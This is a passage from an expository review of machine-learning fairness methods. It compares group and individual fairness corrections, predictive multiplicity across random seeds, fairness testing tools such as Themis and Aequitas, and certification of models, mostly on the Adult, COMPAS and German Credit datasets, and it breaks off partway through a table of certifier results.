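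Hardt and colleagues' coin toss has a visible effect when the separate cut-offs target equalised odds instead. On Adult, these cut-offs changed 4.6% of predictions in an average run, but only 1.6% were changed in all ten runs. On COMPAS, most of the changes still recurred.

To measure how far the methods agreed, Krco and colleagues divided the number of people whom every method affected by the number whom at least one affected. This overlap was below 9% on every dataset. A low overlap is weaker evidence that the methods disagree when they change very different numbers of predictions. On a dataset of credit customers, one method changed 0.4% of predictions and another 18.4%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2%. On Adult, it could have reached about 45%, so the low overlap does show that the methods chose different people.

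The methods also achieved parity at different acceptance rates, as these figures for Adult show:

| Model | Men predicted to have a high income | Women predicted to have a high income |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject-option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% |

Both methods nearly equalised the rates, but learned fair representations did so by doubling the women's rate, while reject-option classification left the women's rate unchanged and cut the men's by two-thirds. If these predictions decided who got a loan, women as a group would gain only from learned fair representations.

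Corrections usually help one group and harm the other. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on income, credit, crime, marketing and healthcare data. The methods produced large increases in the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and large decreases in the other group's rate in 31.3% to 62.5%. Compared with applying the best method to everyone, applying it only to the disadvantaged group avoided the other group's losses and raised the overall acceptance rate by just 0.01 on average. A bank with a fixed number of loans would still have to give fewer to the other group.

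Some individual changes in Krco and colleagues' experiments did not narrow the gap. With exponentiated gradient reduction on Adult, over 37% of the changes favoured a man or disadvantaged a woman. Such changes might help keep the model accurate, but a woman who lost a favourable prediction would have reason to ask why. The methods also failed to help everyone in the disadvantaged group. Among people under 26, one sex's acceptance rate was generally less than half the other's, even though the rates were nearly equal overall.

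Group scores give a bank little help in choosing between methods. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) found that most methods can achieve comparable results after tuning, and that one may appear better because of how the test was set up. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that even a single model's fairness scores can vary widely with design and evaluation choices. A bank could therefore choose a method for other reasons and find a test that supports the choice.

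### Reordering within groups

A correction may move women up relative to men without changing the order among the women. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) examined whether common methods preserve this order. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.78, for example, means that about 11% of pairs changed places.

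The table shows their results for women in Adult, converted to shares of reversed pairs. The next column gives the chance that the model ranks a woman with a high income above a woman without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The acceptance rate covers men and women together.

| Method | Pairs of women reversed | Ranking accuracy among women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.811 | 24.7% |
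| Learned fair representations | 50% | 0.501 | 0.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | 14% | 0.824 | 17.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11% | 0.834 | 16.1% |
| Meta fair classifier | 18% | 0.789 | 17.8% |
| Reject-option classification | 0% | 0.811 | 39.3% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0% | 0.811 | 15.1% |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 0% | 0.811 | 16.7% |

Learned fair representations ordered women essentially at random. Adversarial debiasing also reversed the order of many pairs, but its new order was more accurate than the old one, so the changes were not simply arbitrary. The zero for equalised-odds post-processing is misleading because the method leaves the scores unchanged but reverses decisions without regard to them. A woman with a lower score can therefore get a favourable decision while one with a higher score loses hers.

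Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering people within a group can be justified only if bias distorts comparisons within that group. For instance, bias might underrate women who took a career break. If bias instead makes every woman's score 10% too low, the order among women is still correct, and a bank that uses a cut-off of 0.50 for men can correct the bias with a cut-off of 0.45 for women. Most of the methods they tested reorder people without any stated assumption that bias distorts comparisons within a group. Separate cut-offs avoid reordering, but the bank must know each applicant's group and be allowed to use it.

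The acceptance rates on Adult range from 0.5% to 39.3%, although 23.9% of people in the data have a high income. These differences distort consistency scores and matter to any organisation with a fixed number of loans or jobs to give out. Goethals and colleagues recommend comparing methods by how well they rank people within each group, then setting the cut-offs so that the organisation accepts the number of people it needs.

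The same method can produce very different acceptance rates in different studies. On the Adult dataset, reject-option classification accepted about 9% of people in Krco and colleagues' experiment and 39.3% in Goethals and colleagues'. Learned fair representations accepted about 17% in the first and 0.5% in the second. Goethals and colleagues used default settings, whereas Krco and colleagues tuned theirs, so many people's predictions depended on a programmer's settings.

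### A different random seed

Training often uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Two models that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), later published as *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, tested whether group corrections make such disagreements more common.

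Ten models trained with different seeds to predict students' performance mostly agreed with each other. After a group correction was applied to each model, their predictions remained consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. In a similar experiment on Brazilian university entrance exams, corrections reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. However, the corrected models disagreed much more about many of the students, which neither the gap nor the accuracy measures.

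Part of the increase could arise because some corrected models give only yes-or-no answers, and switching between 0 and 1 is a larger change than moving from a score of 0.45 to 0.55. Long and colleagues therefore converted the original models' scores into yes-or-no answers too. Among students whose predictions still varied noticeably before or after correction, the largest group was those on whom all the original models had agreed.

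Adding a fairness requirement can increase the number of models that tie for best. Suppose a bank's single most accurate cut-off has an equalised-odds gap of 0.15, and a regulator allows only 0.10. The bank might reach 0.10 by moving the cut-off either up or down, with the same loss of accuracy. It would then have two equally good cut-offs, and applicants whose scores lie between them would get a loan only if the bank chose the lower one.

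Long and colleagues also prove that group fairness puts no useful limit on this disagreement. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different 10% of every group. All ten would be 90% accurate in each group, but each person would get a wrong prediction from exactly one of them. This is a worst case, and real models may agree much more often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) derives the minimum average agreement among a set of about equally accurate models on the people in a dataset.

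How much such disagreement matters depends partly on whom it affects. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) asks whether the harm is serious if only very uncertain predictions change, or if every group faces the same risk of change. Krco and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed predictions close to the cut-off, where the records give little reason to prefer either answer. But if predictions vary more for women than for men, the unpredictability itself disadvantages women as a group.

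### Uncorrected models are arbitrary too

An ordinary model also depends on its seed, its training sample and its designer's choices, so its uncorrected decisions are not a neutral standard. This weakens some of Krco and colleagues' evidence, because they compared each corrected model with a single original model and did not measure how many predictions would change if they retrained the original with another seed. Some of the changes they attribute to learned fair representations and adversarial debiasing may be ordinary variation between training runs. Post-processing doesn't have this problem because it starts from the original model's predictions.

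Long and colleagues' experiments do include this comparison, and they show an increase beyond ordinary variation. The increase was uneven on the Brazilian data, where two of the corrections made scores vary less than before for the more stable half of students and much more for the other half. It was also avoidable, since another correction produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

Dependence on a random seed is a different problem from the coin toss in equalised-odds post-processing. Once trained, a model that makes hard decisions without further randomness gives applicants with identical records the same answer, whatever seed was used to train it. A refused loan applicant can still object that an equally good model would have approved the loan, and the bank may have no reason to prefer the model it used.

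One remedy is to average the scores of many models. If the models vary independently, averaging 30 of them makes a person's score vary about 5.5 times less. In Long and colleagues' experiments, averages of 17 models on one dataset and 30 on the other brought the variation back to the level of the original models, and the group gaps stayed small. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker, requiring about 1,200 models to ensure a 99% chance that two such averages give the same person scores within 0.1 of each other. They also can't guarantee that an average of fair models is fair, although it was in their tests. The survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also reports that averaging can often reduce disagreement while maintaining group fairness.

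Averaging models makes the outcome more predictable but not necessarily more deserved. If 51 of 100 models would approve one applicant and 49 would approve another who is almost identical, a majority vote always approves the first and refuses the second. Hard cut-offs have the same problem, and Jain and colleagues' argument for lotteries applies to the refused applicant.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes combining models and giving no prediction when they disagree too much. A loan officer would then decide both applications. This avoids presenting a near-tie as a clear result, but the officer's decision may be just as arbitrary, as the former jurors' disagreements over bail suggest.

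## Do methods designed for individual fairness achieve it?

Some mitigation methods penalize a model for treating similar people differently, which standard methods don't do. Others change the data or the outputs for the same purpose. In their designers' own experiments, these methods nearly always improve individual fairness and usually reduce accuracy by at most four percentage points. The improvement is often smaller when researchers measure it another way, and a model that makes decisions by applying a cut-off to a score still gives opposite decisions to some very similar people.

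### Changing the training data

The earliest of these methods rewrite people's records before training. Learned fair representations, proposed by Zemel and colleagues in 2013, is designed to hide the protected attribute. Oldfield and colleagues found that it can reach perfect consistency by labelling every borrower a good risk. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum proposed iFair and pairwise fair representations in 2019. Zhao and Ng describe both as building comparisons between similar people into the data, so that models trained on it tend to treat those people alike.

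iFlipper (2023) leaves the features alone and flips some of the labels, so that similar people more often share one. If one of two nearly identical borrowers repaid and the other defaulted, the method might record both as having repaid. The model then has less reason to separate such borrowers, but it learns from an outcome that never happened. Zhao and Ng tried three strengths of the method on Adult. With each of them, about 55% of people received a predicted probability that differed by more than 0.005 from the average among similar people.

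### Comparing people with altered copies of themselves

Another family of methods changes the protected attribute in a person's record, as the flip test does, and corrects any difference in the result. The simplest, from *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, works on a finished model. It calculates how much the score of each member of the disadvantaged group would rise if they belonged to the other group. It then marks just enough people, starting with those who would gain most, to bring the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates between 0.8 and 1.25. A second model learns to identify such people from their other features. If it identifies a new applicant, that applicant gets the decision that an otherwise identical member of the other group would have received. Suppose it identifies Ford, who scores 0.54 but would score 0.61 in group 0. If the cut-off is 0.60,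 the bank lends to Ford.

The paper's tests used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with two protected attributes for each. The method never increased the share of people who failed the flip test, whereas equalised-odds post-processing and reject-option classification sometimes did. Reject-option classification did more to equalise acceptance rates in five of the six tests. The method was almost certain to improve the flip score, though, because it corrects the people who fail that test. If the model never receives the protected attribute, the method has nothing to correct, however unequal the decisions are.

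Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, look for the most damaging alteration instead of flipping a single entry. Their method, SenSR, uses a Mahalanobis distance that gives no weight to directions associated with sex or race, so changes in those directions cost nothing. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of people from the training data, each with features x and label y.
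2. Replace each x with the x′ that maximises loss(x′, y) − c · d²(x, x′), where c is a charge for distance.
3. Raise c if the people moved further on average than a fixed limit allows, and lower it if they moved less.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered people.

Changing a woman's record into a man's therefore doesn't count toward the search's limit, but a large change in a feature unrelated to sex or race uses it up. A model that performs well even under the worst changes the limit allows can't depend much on sex or race.

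Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on the Adult dataset. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The last column compares the shares of men and women in the same income class that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for every race and gender | Same prediction for husband and wife | Gap between men and women |
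|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 0.179 |
| Removing the sensitive directions from the data | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 0.068 |

Simply removing the sensitive directions gave a perfect result on the race and gender test with almost no loss of accuracy. SenSR's advantage is in the last two columns. Yurochkin and colleagues see the husband and wife test as evidence that the fairness generalises, because training did not use that swap directly. But one of the directions SenSR ignores comes from predicting gender from the other features, and "husband" or "wife" almost perfectly predicts gender, so training probably covered the swap indirectly. Adversarial debiasing, which targets group fairness, more than halved the gap between men and women but did worse than no correction on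 both tests of individual fairness.

SenSR gives every altered copy of a person that person's original label, so it pushes the predictions for all the copies towards the recorded outcome, even if that outcome was unfair. Its successor, *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), instead penalises differences between the model's predictions for comparable people.

### The Siamese method and its 8.78% gain

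Li, Wu and Su, in *Accurate Fairness* (2023), tie fairness to the recorded outcome deliberately. They write x for a person's ordinary features, a for their protected attributes and y for their outcome. For every possible value a′ of the protected attributes, including the person's own, the model f must satisfy

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K · d((x, a), (x, a′))

where K is a constant, like L in the Lipschitz condition. When a′ equals a, the distance is zero, so the prediction must be correct. Only a model that never makes a mistake could satisfy this for everybody, and training can only get as close as possible.

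Their method makes a copy of each person for every combination of protected attributes. Adult has two genders, 71 ages and five races, so each of its 45,222 people can have up to 710 versions, or about 32 million records in total. A Siamese network, a set of identical models that share their parameters, processes all the versions of one person together. Training penalises any version whose prediction differs from the person's real outcome. A variant that needs less computation uses only the highest and lowest value of each attribute.

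Under this narrow idea of similarity, two people count as similar only if they match on everything except the protected attributes. Clark and Evans don't qualify because their incomes differ by $500.

Li and colleagues compared the method with four earlier ones on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. The table gives the results for neural networks, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Same prediction for all versions | Consistency | Gap in acceptance rates |
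|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 93.3% | 0.928 | 0.105 |
| Learned fair representations | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.970 | 0.096 |
| iFair | 76.3% | 91.3% | 0.976 | 0.110 |
| SenSR | 64.8% | 82.2% | 0.957 | 0.077 |
| SenSeI | 85.1% | 99.4% | 0.957 | 0.058 |
| Siamese method | 87.4% | 98.6% | 0.934 | 0.111 |

They report that the Siamese method improves individual fairness by 1.02% to 8.78% over the best existing techniques. The larger figure comes from the second column of results and matches the gain over the average of the four rivals (90.7%), which SenSR's poor result pulls down. SenSeI did better than the Siamese method, whose gain over no correction was 5.7%.

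The methods' ranking depends on the measure. The two methods that change the training data had the highest consistency but scored below the untreated model on the altered copies. That gap was smaller than the variation in their results between runs. The Siamese method did well on the copies, which it had trained on, but hardly improved consistency. A model without access to sex, age or race would score 100% on the copies, but the comparison doesn't include one.

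The Siamese method also left the gap in acceptance rates as wide as before. Li and colleagues report a gap of only 0.003 on data that includes all the altered copies. In that data, men and women have the same ordinary features by construction, so the result is not evidence about the gap among real applicants.

The accuracies that Li and colleagues report look too high. Biswas and Rajan tested a German Credit model that was 74% accurate and an Adult model that was 85% accurate. Even with perfect accuracy on COMPAS, the average across the three datasets would be about 86%. Li and colleagues may have used an easier version of a task or scored the models partly on their training data.

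Their test on 68,191 records from Ctrip, a travel company, left more room for improvement. The models predicted which room service to recommend, and the researchers treated six booking habits as protected attributes. The share of customers whose prediction stayed the same rose from 52% to 90% in one model and from 35% to 96% in another, while accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

### Linking similar people

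Altered copies can't protect two real people who differ slightly in income or debts. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, compare real people with each other. They draw a graph in which a link joins any two people within a chosen distance, with more weight for closer pairs. If no metric is available, a human judge can say which pairs to link. The method then replaces the original scores ŷ with new scores f that minimise

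Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The first sum is over everyone and keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second counts each linked pair once, weighted by wᵢⱼ, and pulls the scores of linked people together. The penalty weight λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose Lopez, Moore and Nolan have scores of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.60. Moore resembles both of the others, so two links of weight 1 join Moore to Lopez and to Nolan. Lopez and Nolan are too different to link. At the minimum, each new score is a weighted average of the person's original score and the new scores of the people they are linked to:

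f = (ŷ + λ · sum of linked scores) / (1 + λ · number of links)

Moore's score stays at 0.50 because the upward and downward pulls on it cancel. Lopez's score becomes (0.80 + 0.50λ)/(1 + λ), and Nolan's rises by as much as Lopez's falls.

| λ | Lopez | Moore | Nolan | Gap between linked people | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Lopez |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Lopez |
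| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | nobody |

With λ = 1, the score gap between linked people halves, but no decision changes. With λ = 4, Lopez's score falls below the cut-off, so all three people get the same decision. The average score is still 0.50, but the acceptance rate drops from a third to zero.

The result also depends on the links. If the judge decides that Moore and Nolan are not similar after all, and λ is 4, Lopez scores 0.67 and Moore 0.63, so both get loans. Whether Lopez gets a loan therefore depends on whether the judge considers two other applicants alike, even though Lopez's own application is unchanged.

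Petersen and colleagues compared smoothing with a stricter alternative, which finds the closest scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair. They used a model that rates words as positive or negative and should give all personal names similar ratings. On 757 words and names, the strict version took seven minutes and smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. At one setting, the strict version was 89.4% accurate, while smoothing kept accuracy at 95% and still met the strict version's limit for every pair of names. Almost all the pairs that exceeded the limit under smoothing were far apart, where a large difference in treatment matters less.

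They also tested smoothing on BERT, an early language model, in two tasks: predicting people's occupations from their biographies and identifying toxic comments.

| Method | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Same occupation after swapping names and pronouns | Comments: balanced accuracy | Same label for all 50 identity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |
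| Graph smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |

In the comment test, the researchers inserted 50 words such as "gay" and "muslim" into each comment, one at a time, and checked whether the label ever changed. Smoothing raised the share of comments whose label never changed by 22 percentage points, with a small loss of accuracy, but one comment in six still changed label for at least one word. These percentages are based on final labels, so smoothing did change decisions in this experiment.

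The basic version of the penalty is strongest where many similar people cluster together, so people with unusual records, who may belong to a small minority, get less protection. Petersen and colleagues' alternative version gives sparse and crowded regions equal weight. In the experiment with names, it left a smaller gap between typically white and typically African-American names but allowed more variation among names overall.

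### Current work with graphs

The researchers who developed graph smoothing for post-processing later introduced a version that works during training, as Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues recount. Zhao and Ng's 2026 method, local predictive consistency, changes what the penalty measures. It compares each person's prediction with a weighted average over their neighbourhood, in which closer people count for more:

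rᵢ = fᵢ − Σ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ

The weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each person. Training penalises the average of the squared differences rᵢ². rᵢ gives every individual a score, unlike a list of unfair pairs, so a bank can see whose prediction differs from those for similar people.

A person can have a difference of zero even when their neighbours are treated very differently from them. Before smoothing, Moore's score of 0.50 is exactly the average of Lopez's 0.80 and Nolan's 0.20, so Moore's difference is zero even though both neighbours' scores are 0.30 away. Zhao and Ng acknowledge this and call their measure a relaxation of the pairwise condition. People with no neighbours also get a perfect score automatically. They make up 1.5% of the test data in Adult but about a quarter in a small medical dataset.

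On Adult, Zhao and Ng compared the new penalty with older methods by the share of people whose predicted probability was more than 0.005 out of line:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | People out of line |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| iFlipper, setting with fewest people out of line | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on linked pairs | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on distance from neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% |

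They chose the strength of the last two penalties to match SenSeI's share, so the three methods are best compared on accuracy. Both penalties beat SenSeI by more than two percentage points. They differ from each other by only 0.2 points on a single split of the data, which is too little to show that averaging is better. Averaging had a clearer advantage on COMPAS and on some, but not all, of the datasets where the task was to predict an amount or a survival time.

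A variant puts more weight on the people furthest out of line. In a test predicting employees' salaries, its most extreme form cut the share of people out of line from 7.6% to 1.3% but raised the average prediction error by a third.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use graphs to try to achieve both individual and group fairness. Their method repeatedly moves each person's score a small step towards the scores of the people they are linked to. For individual fairness, each person is linked to their nearest neighbours or to everyone within a fixed distance. For group fairness, the graph includes an artificial member for each protected group, linked to everyone in that group and to the other artificial members, which pulls the groups' average scores together. The table gives average changes from ordinary logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, in percentage points.

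| Links | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Disagreement with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −1.7 | −13.2 | −4.5 |
| People within a fixed distance | −1.4 | −5.8 | −0.8 |
| Protected groups | −2.7 | −11.0 | −1.7 |
| Nearest neighbours and groups | −1.6 | +0.9 | −2.7 |
| Fixed distance and groups | −0.1 | +6.4 | −0.5 |

Both combined graphs left the gap between groups about the same or wider, although in theory a combined graph should satisfy both requirements if the process runs for long enough. Nearest-neighbour links alone did best on both kinds of fairness, and only they reduced disagreement by more than the reported margin of variation. The 99th percentile of the Lipschitz ratios barely changed with any graph.

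Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain the smaller group gap by noting that nearest neighbours often include members of both groups. The example with three applicants suggests that the gap could also shrink simply because fewer people get a favourable decision. This happens when smoothing pulls high scores towards an average that is below the cut-off, and it can by itself narrow the gap and reduce disagreement. The averages in the table don't include acceptance rates, so they aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

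### Do the gains survive another measure or new data?

Most of these experiments tested a method with the same kind of similarity it had used to make its corrections. The 2018 correction targets failures of the flip test and was evaluated by flip scores. The Siamese method trains on altered copies and was evaluated by the number of copies that got the same prediction. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues deliberately use Euclidean distance throughout, and note that a different metric might give different results. A good score on such a test shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the model treats similar people alike under a metric that a regulator or an applicant would choose.

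Zhao and Ng provide one of the few direct checks. They measured the average difference in predicted probability between linked people, which can't cancel out as the differences from a neighbourhood average can. With the strongest penalty, the improvement was much smaller on this measure:

| Dataset | Reduction in distance from neighbours' average | Reduction in difference between linked people |
|---|---|---|
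| Adult | 81% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 99.8% | 68% |

Individual fairness improves on both measures, but the method's own measure greatly overstates the gain on the Adult dataset. The check still uses the same metric to decide who is similar, so it tests the measure's formula but not the choice of neighbours.

SenSR's results changed more when other researchers tested it. In Yurochkin and colleagues' experiment, it raised the share of people whose prediction stayed the same for every race and gender from 86.5% to 98.4%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which also varied age, SenSR lowered the corresponding share from 93.3% to 82.2% and accuracy from 87.1% to 64.8%. Its results varied widely between runs, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference.

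Yurochkin and colleagues also found that a model can fit its fairness test too closely. They trained a model to rate words as positive or negative, then compared its ratings of typically white and typically African-American names. They gave SenSR either the 94 test names or a list of about 11,000 New York baby names that included only 32 of them. They also compared the ratings of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" to test the model on something other than names.

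| Names used in training | Gap between white and African-American names | Gap between Italian and Mexican food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 4.10 |
| The test names | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| New York baby names | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Training on the test names gave the better result for names but left a gap nearly five times as large for food. Both versions improved on the original model, and the one trained on the broader list generalized much better. Experiments on Adult and COMPAS rarely include a test like this. They usually hold back some people from the same dataset, which shows whether a method works on new people from the same population but not whether it works on another bank's customers.

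### Do the final decisions change?

Zhao and Ng also checked yes-or-no predictions, using five nearest neighbours. These are their results without the penalty and with its strongest setting:

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.893 → 0.947 | 0.880 → 0.990 |
| People who agree with fewer than half of their neighbours | 8.6% → 4.4% | 9.6% → 0.7% |
| Chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one | 0.877 → 0.874 | 0.674 → 0.618 |

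On Adult, the penalty halved the number of people whose decision differed from most of their neighbours', with almost no loss in the model's ability to rank people. On COMPAS, it removed nearly all the disagreement, but also about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Giving nearly everybody the same prediction would also produce a consistency of 0.99, and the results tables don't include the acceptance rates needed to check whether this happened. The COMPAS file has 7,214 people, the same number as the version in which Barenstein found surplus reoffenders.

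Smoothing can reduce the number of similar people on opposite sides of a cut-off, but it doesn't remove the jump in outcomes there. It can also bring more people close to the cut-off, because it draws scores together. If the bank used the scores as the chances of getting a loan, smoothing with λ = 1 would reduce Lopez's advantage over Moore from 30 percentage points to 15. Under the bank's cut-off, Lopez would still get a loan and Moore wouldn't.

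## Can individual fairness be tested or proved for a finished model?

Testing can show that a finished model is unfair by finding one pair of similar applicants whom it treats differently, but it can't prove the model fair because an untested pair might still fail. A mathematical proof of fairness must cover every possible applicant in a stated region of the input space. Computers can produce such proofs for simple models and small neural networks. Most of these proofs cover only changes to a protected attribute, so they don't guarantee similar treatment for people like Clark and Evans, whose incomes differ by $500.

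### Searching for unfair decisions

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a program that applies the flip test to invented people. Themis makes up an applicant at random, runs the model, then tries every other value of the protected attribute. If any other value changes the decision, the applicant counts as a case of discrimination. Themis stops when it can estimate the share of such cases precisely enough. For a margin of error of five percentage points at 99% confidence, it needs fewer than 700 invented applicants.

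The researchers tested 20 models trained on Adult or German Credit, including 12 produced by methods meant to avoid discrimination. One of those 12, trained on Adult to avoid discriminating by gender, changed its decision for 11.3% of invented people when only their gender changed, and for 38.4% when only their race changed. Its acceptance rates for men and women differed by only 0.5 percentage points, because some of the changes favoured men and others favoured women.

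Changing several attributes together can reveal far more people whose decision depends on them. In an ordinary model trained on the Adult dataset, changing race alone altered the decision for 0.05% of invented people, but changing race and country together altered it for 98.1%. Part of that increase arises because a person is counted if any alternative changes the decision, and there are dozens of countries to try.

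Random search works badly when violations are rare. Suppose a bank uses a cut-off of 0.600 for one group and 0.601 for the other. If the invented applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one in a thousand would get a different decision in the other group. Many later programs therefore search in two phases, as described in the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022). The global phase looks for a few violations anywhere, and the local phase makes small changes to those cases to find more. Aequitas, the first two-phase program, samples cases at random, then changes features other than group membership in each case where it finds a violation.

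*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes a search guided by the network's gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each feature. The search moves an invented person towards the cut-off, where a change of sex or race is most likely to reverse the decision. This takes far fewer attempts, but the tester needs access to the network's internal workings, whereas Themis and Aequitas need only its outputs.

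Invented people can also be implausible, such as a 19-year-old widower with a doctorate. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even programs with full access to a model often fail to produce natural cases. A violation involving such a person shows that the model is not fair over all possible inputs, but that violation may never harm anyone.

### Clusters of different outcomes

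Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, measure how severe a violation is. They take one application, try different values of the protected attributes and sort the model's scores into bands 0.05 wide. If the scores fall into k bands, the model is k-discriminant. Suppose an applicant would score 0.12 at age 25, 0.31 at 35, 0.33 at 45 and 0.58 at 55. These scores fall into three bands, so k is 3. With a cut-off of 0.60, the flip test would find nothing wrong, because the bank refuses the applicant at every age. The bands are crude, however, because scores of 0.29 and 0.31 count as different, while 0.31 and 0.34 count as the same.

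Their search alternates between a solver and simulated annealing. The solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and limits, finds an application whose score depends on a protected attribute. Simulated annealing then moves between applications to look for a higher k. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse application with a probability that shrinks as the drop in k grows. Accepting some worse applications helps it avoid getting stuck near its first good result.

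Akash and colleagues began with 20 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, trained on Adult or the bank marketing data, and ran the annealing search on 18 of them for four hours each. Depending on the network, between 0.4% and 97.7% of the applications it generated showed discrimination, with a median of 57%. In half of the 12 Adult networks, it found an application whose scores covered all 20 possible bands, so changing only the protected attributes could move that person from nearly the lowest score to nearly the highest. Because the search targets discrimination, these shares don't estimate how many real applicants a network would treat unfairly.

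The researchers left out the other two networks because their solver had found no violation in either, and they called both certified fair. But in the same comparison, an older solver-based program from Biswas's *Fairify* (2022) found violations in both.

### Retraining a network or refusing to decide

Akash and colleagues then tried two remedies. They retrained each network on discriminatory applications from the search, and added rules that stop a network from deciding certain applications. To write the rules, they generated 5,000 variations on the worst cases and fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the 5% with the highest k from the rest. One rule covers people who don't live with a spouse and work about 40 to 64 hours a week, with further conditions on employer, country and investment income.

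| Version of the network | Generated applications showing discrimination (median of 18 networks) |
|---|---|
| Original | 57% |
| Original with rules | 6% |
| Retrained | 29% |
| Retrained with rules | 24% |

The search still found violations in 17 of the 18 retrained networks, and in six it found more than before. It found none in the remaining network, but when the researchers added rules to that network and searched again, they found nine violations on average. Rules that only refuse applications can't create violations, so the first search must have missed them. Retraining also raised the highest k in six networks, in one case from 17 to 20.

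Rules alone worked best for most networks, although they raised the share from 53% to 69% in one. They also leave the refused applications for someone else to decide. The published accuracy is the same with and without the rules for nearly every network, so it doesn't reflect how many applications a network would refuse.

### How a proof works

Certification replaces the search with a calculation in three steps:

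1. State the property. For every two possible applicants x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the scores must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the difference in scores over all those pairs.
3. Accept the model if the limit is at most δ. Reject it if some actual pair differs by more than δ. Otherwise, return "unknown".

For a simple model, the second step takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a bank's score is 0.5 + 0.3 × income − 0.2 × debts, with both features scaled from 0 to 1, and two applicants count as similar if they differ by at most 0.1 on each. Their scores can then differ by at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05. This bound holds for every similar pair, so the bank can prove the property for any δ of 0.05 or more.

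A neural network is harder to check because its neurons respond to their inputs in curves or bends. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, enclose each curve between straight line segments, one set above it and one below. They put two copies of the network, one for each applicant, into a single optimisation problem. A solver gradually lowers the upper limit on the difference and looks for pairs that come close to it. Suppose δ is 0.10. A limit of 0.08 proves the network fair, and an actual pair that differs by 0.13 proves it unfair. If the worst pair so far differs by 0.07 and the limit is still 0.15, we don't yet know whether the network is fair. More time or more line segments may settle it, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

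A certifier is sound if it never accepts an unfair model, and complete if it always reaches the right answer. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) present a certifier that is sound and complete for linear models. For models with curved boundaries, they give up completeness to keep the calculation manageable.

No certifier can remove the jump in decisions at a cut-off, so researchers either limit differences in scores, as Benussi and colleagues do, or compare only people who differ in nothing but the protected attribute. John and colleagues' definition also permits small differences in income and other features, but they set those differences to zero in their experiments.

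### What certifiers have proved

| Certifier | Property | Models | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | Same decision whatever the protected attribute | 24 linear and curved models with 8 to 20 features | 0.1 seconds to 78 minutes | 10 proved fair, 10 proved unfair, 4 unknown |
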